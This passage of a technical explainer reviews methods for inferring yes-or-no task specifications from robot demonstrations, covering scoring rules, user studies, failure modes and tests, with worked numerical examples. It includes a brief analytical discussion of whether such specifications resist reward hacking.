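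### A study with 250 people

Vazquez-Chanlatte tested the method on 250 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. He told them that a robot on a windy grid was following some number of rules, each of the form "go to this colour", "avoid this colour" or "if on this colour, then go to that one". A path was good if it obeyed every rule.

He assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the showing condition, people watched animations of runs chosen by the teaching program. In the doing condition, they watched two runs drawn from the policy for the task. Everyone did five tasks in random order, with randomised colours. For each task, they watched the animations, described the rules in words and then labelled five colour sequences as good or bad. The score was the fraction of correct labels, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

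| Task | What it required | Effect of showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach a colour, with two different colours that each trigger an extra visit | Inconclusive, with widely spread scores |
| 2 and 3 | Visit two colours in order and avoid one or two others | No significant change |
| 4 and 5 | Reach a colour, avoid another, and obey one if-then rule | Scores shifted upwards |

The pattern is consistent with the runs. On tasks 2 and 3, the two kinds of demonstration looked much alike, because doing the task necessarily reveals all of it. On tasks 4 and 5, the runs meant to do the task rather than teach it never triggered the if-then rule. The teaching program chose runs in which the wind blew the robot onto the triggering colour, so viewers saw both the accident and the response. For task 1, Vazquez-Chanlatte thinks two short runs were too few to show every branch of the rule.

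The size of the benefit is hard to estimate because the dissertation plots the averages with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give numerical effect sizes or group sizes. The axis shows the fraction of correct answers above 0.5 and is marked only up to 0.2, so even the better group probably averaged not much more than 70% correct. If the groups were equal in size and all answers independent, a difference of about four percentage points on tasks 4 and 5 would stand out from chance. The difference actually needed is larger because people differ in ability.

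Each condition also used one fixed pair of runs per task. A different draw of doing runs might have included a gust into the water and narrowed the gap. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that people learn an if-then rule better from runs that trigger it. It did not test whether a program infers tasks better when people teach it.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

The maximum-entropy model describes a demonstrator who tries to succeed and otherwise acts at random. A person who follows this advice no longer fits that model, because they choose runs for their effect on the viewer.

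People choose informative demonstrations without being told how. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 usable participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those asked to show a partner where the reward was took the path that best revealed their goal in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to collect the reward (standard error 0.17 for both). In another experiment, with 58 usable participants, those who were teaching wandered over several harmless colours and looped where two of them met, to signal that both were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned more from the teachers than from the others, even though it assumed that everyone was only doing the task.

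Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether the learner should assume that it is being taught. They call a learner literal if it assumes that people are just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching. They proved an ordering for any situation in which human and learner share the same payoff, from best to worst:

1. a teaching human with a pedagogic learner
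2. a teaching human with a literal learner
3. a human just doing the task, with a literal learner
4. a human just doing the task, with a pedagogic learner

The proof has three steps. A pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a human who teaches, so it does at least as well with that human as a literal learner does. Teaching is by definition at least as helpful to a literal learner as just doing the task. A literal learner is the best response to a human who just does the task, so it does at least as well with that human as a pedagogic learner does. A learner that wrongly expects teaching therefore does worse than one that wrongly expects none.

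On data from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal learner did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence for one explanation, that people vary in how much they teach. The experiment used numerical rewards, but the proof also covers yes-or-no tasks. The maximum-entropy model is a literal learner, so these results make it a reasonable default.

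The step from third place to second assumes that the teaching helps a literal learner, but with yes-or-no tasks it can make the learner do worse. In a constructed deterministic example, a robot acting at random completes the real task 1% of the time and gets wet in a fifth of those successes. The teacher wants to show the drying rule, so the robot goes through water and dries off in most of the ten demonstrations. The incorrect task competing with the real one is "do the task, and get wet at least once".

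| Runs in which the robot gets wet | Score of the real task (nats) | Score of the rival (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 46.1 | 62.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 46.1 | 44.7 |

The learner has wrongly inferred a requirement from the teacher's emphasis, much as it can from a habit. A single dry run among ten is not enough to correct the error. With two runs, one wet and one dry, the real task leads by 4.4 nats. Vazquez-Chanlatte expects a showing teacher to give this kind of pair, with one run to show that a wet robot must dry off and another to show that getting wet is optional.

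When wind can push the robot off course, repeatedly demonstrating a rule can lower that rule's score. For example, a teacher might walk the robot along the edge of the lava ten times to show that it never steps in. With a slip risk of 1/32 per pass and θ = 10, this lowers the score of "avoid lava" by about 3 nats.

### Testing an inferred task

Some tests need only the existing recordings. With the prior included, the inferred task should score clearly higher than the trivial task that allows any behavior. If it doesn't, there may be too few runs, the real task may be missing from the candidate class, or the map may be wrong.

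A task and its negation have equal fitted scores, so comparing them means checking that the observed success rate is clearly above the random rate. If random action satisfies a task 60% of the time and four of five demonstrations satisfy it, the score is only 0.46 nats. The score would be zero if one more of the five had failed.

The most informative alternatives to the inferred task are those that differ from it least. An analyst can produce them by deleting each clause in turn or by redirecting one transition of the DFA. If deleting a clause leaves the score unchanged, the demonstrations provide no evidence for that clause.

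When several candidate tasks remain plausible, relying on the most probable one can be misleading. Suppose the most probable task has a probability of 30% and doesn't forbid red tiles, while seven others have 10% each and do forbid them. The probability that red tiles are forbidden is then 70%. Vazquez-Chanlatte recommends adding up the probabilities in this way for safety questions, but notes that DISS, which searches for the best task, would need substantial changes to sample from the whole distribution.

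The analyst should then vary the settings, including p and the horizon T. If the ranking changes with p, some demonstrations usually violate one of the leading candidates. T should be varied because it affects different kinds of rule in opposite ways. In a constructed example, a randomly moving robot has, at each step, a 2% chance of finding a charger and an independent 3% chance of touching lava. Each demonstration that satisfies a rule adds ln(1/q) to that rule's score.

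| Horizon | "Reach a charger" (nats per run) | "Avoid lava" (nats per run) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 50 steps | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| 100 steps | 0.14 | 3.05 |

With more time, random action is more likely to find the charger and less likely to stay out of the lava. The two rules tie at about 28 steps. If a clause appears or disappears when the horizon T changes from 20 to 40, its presence depends on the choice of horizon.

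It helps to find the range of prior weights over which the inferred task stays the same. In the earlier example with ten recordings, the 57-bit true task scores higher than the list of recordings when the penalty per bit is above 0.49 nats, and higher than "anything goes" when it is below 0.92. The standard penalty of 0.69 is well inside that range. If a task scores highest only between 0.68 and 0.71, it is selected because of the prior.

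An analyst can use held-out runs to detect a rule that merely describes the recordings. Suppose the analyst infers a task from nine of those ten runs and scores the tenth, with p fixed at 0.9. A rule that just lists the nine runs scores 11.6 nats on each of them and −2.3 on the tenth, while the true task scores 4.5 on every run. This test can't detect a rule that includes the operator's habits, because the same operator's next run will share them, so the held-out runs should come from a different person or starting position. An analyst with only one or two demonstrations has to collect new ones for this test.

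In the remaining tests, the analyst moves the tiles, adds colours that were missing, computes a policy for the inferred task and watches what the robot does. Sampling many runs from a fairly random policy is better than watching one optimal run, because a false permission shows up only when the robot uses it. For example, the DFAs that DISS found differed from the true task mainly after the robot visited one particular tile. A longer horizon, or the same colour in a more central place, could reveal that difference. If two candidates lead to different runs in the new layout, that layout is also a good place to ask for another demonstration.

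Finally, the analyst should combine the inferred task with the known requirements and compute the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy both. After learning the drying rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues confirmed that a controller could satisfy it together with charging and avoiding lava. Checking each rule separately can miss a conflict. If the only charger lies behind water and the grid has no drying tile, a robot can charge, or it can obey the drying rule by never charging, but it cannot do both. The combined success rate is then zero, although each rule alone can reach 100%. A low rate above zero may mean that the wind makes the task difficult, or that the inferred rule contains a false clause that blocks good routes.

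### Do yes-or-no tasks prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation argues that yes-or-no tasks are immune to the kinds of reward hacking that arise from combining rewards ad hoc or from changing the environment.

The claim about changed environments is sound for what a task means, but the agent's behaviour still depends on the workspace. Deleting a charger led the agent with a learned reward through lava, whereas a run through lava still fails "never touch red" after the deletion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a meaning that does not depend on the workspace. However, if a new layout makes success impossible, every action has the same value, and the maximum-entropy agent moves at random, through lava as readily as around it. The same happens after a first accidental step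 into lava, while a numerical penalty for each lava tile would still give the agent a reason to get out.

The claim about combining tasks also holds. *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a poster by Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, criticizes reward functions for having no "common currency", whereas "both rules" has one definite meaning without weighting one rule against the other. But when outcomes depend on chance, the combined task treats every kind of failure as equally bad. Suppose one route always reaches the charger but has a 10% chance of touching lava, and another never touches lava but has a 20% chance of running out of time before reaching the charger. The agent prefers the first route because it satisfies both rules 90% of the time rather than 80%. An engineer who considers touching lava worse than failing to reach the charger has to specify that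 separately, for example by making lava avoidance a strict rule, as in control improvisation.

Neither advantage helps if the rule is wrong. An agent that has learned "reach a charger" from a grid without lava will cross lava whenever that improves its chances, and it will still satisfy its rule. Wrong tile labels cause a similar problem. If the colour sensor reads a lava tile as white, the robot can walk over it without detecting a violation. If 20 lava tiles block useful routes and the sensor misreads each with a probability of 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one looks safe, and a capable planner will find the route that it opens.

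Vazquez-Chanlatte concedes the general point in his introduction, where he writes that "specifying the wrong behavior is still possible - if not inevitable".

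## Deciding whether the model suits the demonstrator

A learner can also return the wrong rule if the demonstrator does not behave as the likelihood assumes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explicitly assume that states and actions are finite, the state is fully visible, every run has the same length, and the runs are independent. Their formulas imply other assumptions, such as that the demonstrator has a single task throughout. The table lists the main assumptions and what Vazquez-Chanlatte and his co-authors offer when one fails.

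| Assumption | How it can fail | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows the dynamics | The demonstrator has wrong beliefs about the wind | Approximate planners, proposed only |
| The full state is visible | The robot cannot see where the charger is | Noisy sensing of regions |
| States and actions are finite | A robot arm moves continuously | Merging similar actions, proposed only |
| The tile labels are known | The sensor misreads a tile | Noisy sensing of regions |
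| Runs have a fixed length | The operator stops early, or the task never ends | Random endings and batteries; endless runs remain open |
| Runs are independent | The operator improves with practice | None |
| There is one fixed task | Two operators want different things | None |
| Successful runs differ only in risk | The operator wants to save time or energy | Random endings, slipping, a known reward |
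| Every action has a different effect | Two buttons do the same thing | Merging equivalent actions |

### What the demonstrator believes and sees

The learner plans with its own model of the world, but the demonstrator acted on a different one, which may also have been wrong. For example, if S succeeds 90% of the time and R succeeds 10% of the time, a demonstrator who has the odds backwards chooses R in the hope of succeeding. With θ = 2.43, each such run scores −1.39 nats under the true task and 0.56 nats under its negation, so the learner concludes that the demonstrator wanted to fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte hopes that the randomness in the maximum-entropy policy will account for small differences between the two models, but it cannot account for a reversal like this one.

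Partial observation causes a similar error. Suppose a charger is in one of two rooms, and a sign near the entrance shows which. A robot that cannot see into the rooms walks to the sign first. A learner that assumes the robot can see everything may infer that visiting the sign is part of the task, because the detour would otherwise serve no purpose. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard tool for such cases, are in general intractable or even undecidable. Causal entropy does extend to partial observation, and *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) uses it there to learn rewards.

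Vazquez-Chanlatte's lighter alternative makes only the colours uncertain. The probability that the robot registers entering a region rises towards the region's centre. The robot therefore heads for the middle of the charger to make its visit count, and keeps away from the edge of the lava. The problem remains an ordinary Markov decision process if the state also stores the previous observation. This approach can model uncertainty about where a region begins, but it can't model a robot that has to search for information.

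For continuous movement, Vazquez-Chanlatte proposes a different fix, which he did not test: treating two actions as the same if their values never differ by more than a small δ under any task. A planner for continuous control could then supply the policy, and the search would still compare a finite number of moves.

### When a run ends

When each step ends the run with probability γ, the analyst can keep the chance of outlasting the maximum length T at or below ε by choosing

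T ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − γ).

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia print ln(ε/1 − γ) instead of ln(ε)/ln(1 − γ). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the correct formula gives 44 steps, while the printed one, read as ln(ε/(1 − γ)), gives −4.5.

A constant chance of ending makes very short runs common. At 10% per step, runs last ten steps on average, but about a third end within four. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests modelling a battery when a constant chance is unrealistic. Suppose a robot starts with five charges, each step uses one with probability one half, and the run ends when none are left. Runs still last ten steps on average, but none ends before the fifth. A demonstrator with such a battery has less reason to hurry at the start, so the learner is less likely to mistake an early detour for a requirement. However, the learner has to know or estimate the battery level.

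None of this covers tasks without an end, such as "keep returning to the charger". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave those to future work.

### Which actions count

Leaving out moves that are impossible in some states, such as "right" at the right-hand edge of a grid, changes the baseline from uniform random action. Suppose any behaviour satisfies the task, and a robot chooses between a corner, where it will have two moves, and the centre, where it will have four. Uniform random action picks each place half the time, but the policy with the most causal entropy picks the centre two times out of three, because having more moves later adds entropy. To restore the uniform baseline, the analyst subtracts ln|A(s)| from the log-sum-exp at every choice, where A(s) is the set of moves available in state s. The total T ln|A| in the score then becomes the sum of ln|A(s)| over the states visited. Without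 this correction, a task's score can rise or fall just because its runs pass through states with many available moves.

Duplicate actions also distort the score. If the agent has two identical buttons for R, the odds of S against R at θ = 2.43 fall from 7:1 to 7:2, and the predicted success rate falls from 80% to 72%. Yet the redundant button adds evidence for the task: a recorded choice of S now scores 0.85 nats, up from 0.56, because random action picks S only a third of the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that all actions are distinct, and their fix for redundant actions concerns the labels that the DFA search guesses. Merging the duplicates in the environment model before computing the policy corrects the score as well.

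### One task, with two outcomes

The score does not depend on the order of the runs. An operator who fails three times and then succeeds seven times gets the same score as one whose three failures are scattered among the ten runs, although the first operator's early runs may be practice. Analysts who suspect practice can score the early and late runs separately.

Mixing tasks is more serious. In a constructed example, one operator drives to a charger five times and another drives to a drying tile five times. Random action reaches each kind of tile in 5% of runs and almost never reaches both. With p fitted, "reach a charger" and "reach a drying tile" each score 8.3 nats on the pooled runs. "Reach either" scores highest, at 23.0 nats, although neither operator was pursuing it. The analyst should keep the operators' recordings separate unless there is good reason to think the operators share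 a task.

Any two different numbers can represent success and failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia require only that the two are not both zero, and the dissertation repeats this condition. The condition is too weak, because if both values are 1, the average reward is 1 whatever the success rate. The scale of the values also matters to an analyst who fixes θ instead of p, because θ = 1 with a reward of 10 for success has the same effect as θ = 10 with a reward of 1.

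A model with only two outcomes, success and failure, fits poorly when a demonstrator tries to keep violations few, because a robot that touches one lava tile fails just as one that touches ten does. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests counting each touch as a failure only with some probability. If that probability is 0.1, a run with one touch succeeds with probability 0.90 and a run with ten touches with probability 0.35, so the robot has a reason to leave the lava after an accident.

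### Counting violations

Another scoring rule starts from the number of violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the violation cost of a run as the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the rule:

Viol(ξ) = min Σ dᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t, with a discount factor d below 1.

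A run that satisfies the rule receives no penalty. The rules concern infinite runs, so the method assumes the demonstrator acts at random once the recording stops.

They offer two scores, and lower is better for both. The state-based score adds up the violation costs of the m recordings and subtracts m times the expected cost of a random agent. The action-based score asks what the demonstrator's choices would lead to on average. It builds a policy that picks evenly among the moves recorded in each situation and moves at random elsewhere, then subtracts the random agent's expected cost from this policy's. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe the comparison as one between an optimal agent and a random one, but the formulas use the demonstrator's recorded behaviour.)

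Kasenberg and Scheutz illustrate the difference with a world that has a good state and a bad one. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, while "don't try" always leads to the bad one. The task is "always be in the good state". In three recordings of ten steps each, the demonstrator tried every time and reached the good state once. The researchers ran a genetic search 20 times for formulas that no other formula beat on both score and length. With the state-based score, 18 of the searches returned a formula that no run can satisfy, and only two returned the true task. With the action-based score, all 20 returned the true task among their answers.

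A yes-or-no likelihood ranks the candidates differently here. The robot starts in the bad state, so the true task, "always be in the good state", has failed before the first move. Every action then has the same value, the causal policy is random, and the task scores zero. "Reach the good state at least once" can score up to 14.6 nats at a high θ, because 21 of the 30 attempts came before any success. Violation cost is the better choice when a task allows degrees of failure, especially when nobody can satisfy it completely.

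The action-based score requires the same information as the causal model: the dynamics, the labels, and the recorded states and actions. It is harder to combine with a prior because it is a discounted count of steps, not a log probability. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore return several formulas that balance score and length differently, and leave the choice to the designer. In the example, the action-based score alone would rank a looser formula, "at every step, be in the good state now or next", above the true task (−0.94 against −0.46).

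Their other experiment used a deterministic world with 77 states, in which a robot vacuums a room and recharges. All 20 searches returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again", and none returned the formula used to generate the recordings. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that such formulas describe the behaviour better, since they are shorter and lead to the same runs. Searching took 5.3 hours on average with the state-based score and 9.1 hours with the action-based one. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that ordinary rewards could express both tasks, so these experiments don't show an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning.

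### Counting clauses

An analyst needs a model of the dynamics to compute a random rate or a causal policy. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) replaces the calculation with a count of clauses. (Ankit Shah is not the Ameesh Shah mentioned earlier.) A candidate joins three kinds of requirement with "and": things that must always hold, subtasks the demonstrator must complete, and pairs of subtasks that must occur in a certain order.

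If a rule has N clauses, each clause can be true or false, which gives 2^N combinations. With no other information, Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely. When an acceptable run satisfies two rules with N₁ and N₂ clauses, the likelihood ratio between them is

2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

This is the non-causal score with p = 1 and a guess of q = 2^(−N), since each run then adds ln(1/q) = N ln 2. The scores also match for runs that a person has labelled unacceptable, where the paper gives a rule that the run violates a weight of 2^N/(2^N − 1), which equals 1/(1 − q) with the same guess. Vazquez-Chanlatte makes the connection more loosely, saying that more clauses usually mean a smaller set of runs and so a lower random rate.

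The guess that each clause halves the rate at which random actions satisfy a task can be badly wrong. Suppose all ten recordings satisfy both "reach a charger" and "avoid red and avoid blue". Random actions reach a charger 5% of the time but avoid both colours 80% of the time, because red and blue tiles are rare. Clause counting favours the two prohibitions by 6.9 nats, while the non-causal score favours the charger task by 27.7 nats.

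In a grid without lava, the two methods also disagree about "never touch red". Under the random rate, the clause makes no difference, but clause counting doubles its likelihood with every run. The prior in the experiments includes each such clause with probability 0.8, so after ten runs clause counting would give odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of a ban on lava.

Failures also count differently under clause counting. Shah and colleagues set their penalty so that one violation cancels four satisfying runs. In the earlier example, all ten runs satisfied rule A (charge and avoid lava), and nine satisfied rule B, which adds drying off. A has two clauses and scores 10 × 2 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. B has three clauses, but its one failure cancels four of its nine successes, so it scores 5 × 3 × ln 2, or 10.4 nats. A therefore scores 3.5 nats higher than B under clause counting, whereas B scored 8.2 nats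 higher under the non-causal score.

The method still worked well when the demonstrations varied enough to violate false clauses. In a simulated world, an agent had to visit four or five places and avoid five threats, whose positions changed in every run. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable when some of the places had a fixed order, and was the most probable when none did. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses. It gave more weight to simple formulas that every run satisfied but that left out most of the task, a failure the size principle prevents.

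Six people were then recorded setting a table, 71 times in all. They had to place the right pieces, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With one prior over orderings, the true formula was always among the top five. With another, which favours longer sequences, the top-ranked formula after all 71 recordings also required the fork to come before the spoon. Only four recordings broke that order, so the learner had inferred a rule from a common habit.

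The method uses neither the actions nor the dynamics, and in the table experiment the motion-capture data reduce to a few facts such as "the fork is in place". But the analyst has to define those facts and list the possible subtasks beforehand.

### Demonstrators who care about cost

The maximum-entropy model does not favor a short route unless a longer one is riskier. By contrast, a method published in 2020 by Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson treats demonstrations as approximately optimal, according to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. They say it works in deterministic worlds and uses that assumption to guess which other runs would satisfy or violate the task.

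A simple test of this kind, constructed for illustration, keeps a candidate only if every recorded run takes at most 10% more steps than the shortest run that satisfies the candidate. Suppose that every recording reaches a charger in six steps and no shorter route exists. "Reach a charger" passes and already accounts for the short runs, so there is no need to add a six-step deadline. With the random rates used earlier, the non-causal score would favour the deadline by 1.6 nats per run. However, the test does worse than the score if the operator is careless and one recording takes eight steps. The test then rejects "reach a charger" even though it is the real task, while the non-causal score still counts the run as a success.

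An analyst who knows how much the demonstrator cares about cost can include that knowledge in the likelihood. This is the setting of maximum-likelihood constraint inference, the approach of Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, which takes a reward as known and infers prohibitions. In a deterministic world, write w(ξ) for the known reward of a run. A demonstrator with no prohibition produces runs with probability proportional to e^w(ξ). Let q_w be the probability that such a demonstrator obeys the prohibition anyway. Banning all other runs divides the probability of each permitted run by q_w, so each demonstration adds

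ln(1/q_w).

With no reward, q_w equals the ordinary random rate q. Only the baseline changes, to a person who minds the cost and has no rule to follow.

Suppose a short route of four steps crosses a blue tile, a long route of eight steps avoids it, and each step has a reward of −1. Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator with no prohibition on blue tiles takes the long route in 1.8% of runs.

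| What ten recordings show | Clause it suggests | Ordinary score (nats) | Score with known cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long route every time | "Never touch blue" | 6.9 | 40.2 |
| The short route every time | "Never take the long route" | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Knowing the step cost strengthens the evidence for a real prohibition and removes almost all of the evidence for a false one, but the assumed cost has to be right. If the demonstrator's actual cost is 0.1 per step, the long route is much less surprising, and ten recordings of it add only 9.1 nats of evidence.

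Vazquez-Chanlatte describes constraint learning as a limiting case in which the agent always satisfies the specification. A single violation then rules out a prohibition, which is too strict for a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes. Setting the success rate p below 1 avoids this problem. In a deterministic world, the closed form of the non-causal model still holds with q_w in place of q, so a permitted run is p/q_w times as probable as under the baseline, and a prohibited run is (1 − p)/(1 − q_w) times as probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte also notes that a fixed reward does not change the gradient in the DFA search, so the same search could look for constraints, though he did not try this.

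### Choosing a score

Kasenberg and Scheutz, Shah and colleagues, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and his co-authors each tested their own scores on their own tasks. Their results therefore don't show which score most often recovers the right task. The choice depends on what the analyst knows about the demonstrator and the world:

- If the same moves nearly always lead to the same states, use the non-causal score. It needs only a random rate for each candidate.
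- If chance matters and the dynamics are known, use the causal score, especially when some of the runs failed.
- If there is no model of the dynamics but there are many varied recordings, count clauses. Remove any clause that the recorded layouts made impossible to break. If a simulator becomes available, replace the guess 2^(−N) with a measured random rate.
- If the demonstrator was limiting the damage in a task that nobody could complete, use violation costs, or let each violation count only some of the time.
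- If the demonstrator was saving time or energy, add the cost to the baseline, and check whether the answer survives a cost half or twice as large.
- If the demonstrator is available, ask about the runs on which the leading candidates disagree. Questions can even replace the demonstrations, as in Ameesh Shah's dissertation.
- If the demonstrator was searching for information, or the recordings mix several tasks, none of these scores fits as it stands. Separate the recordings by operator and purpose, or record new runs in which the robot can see what it needs.
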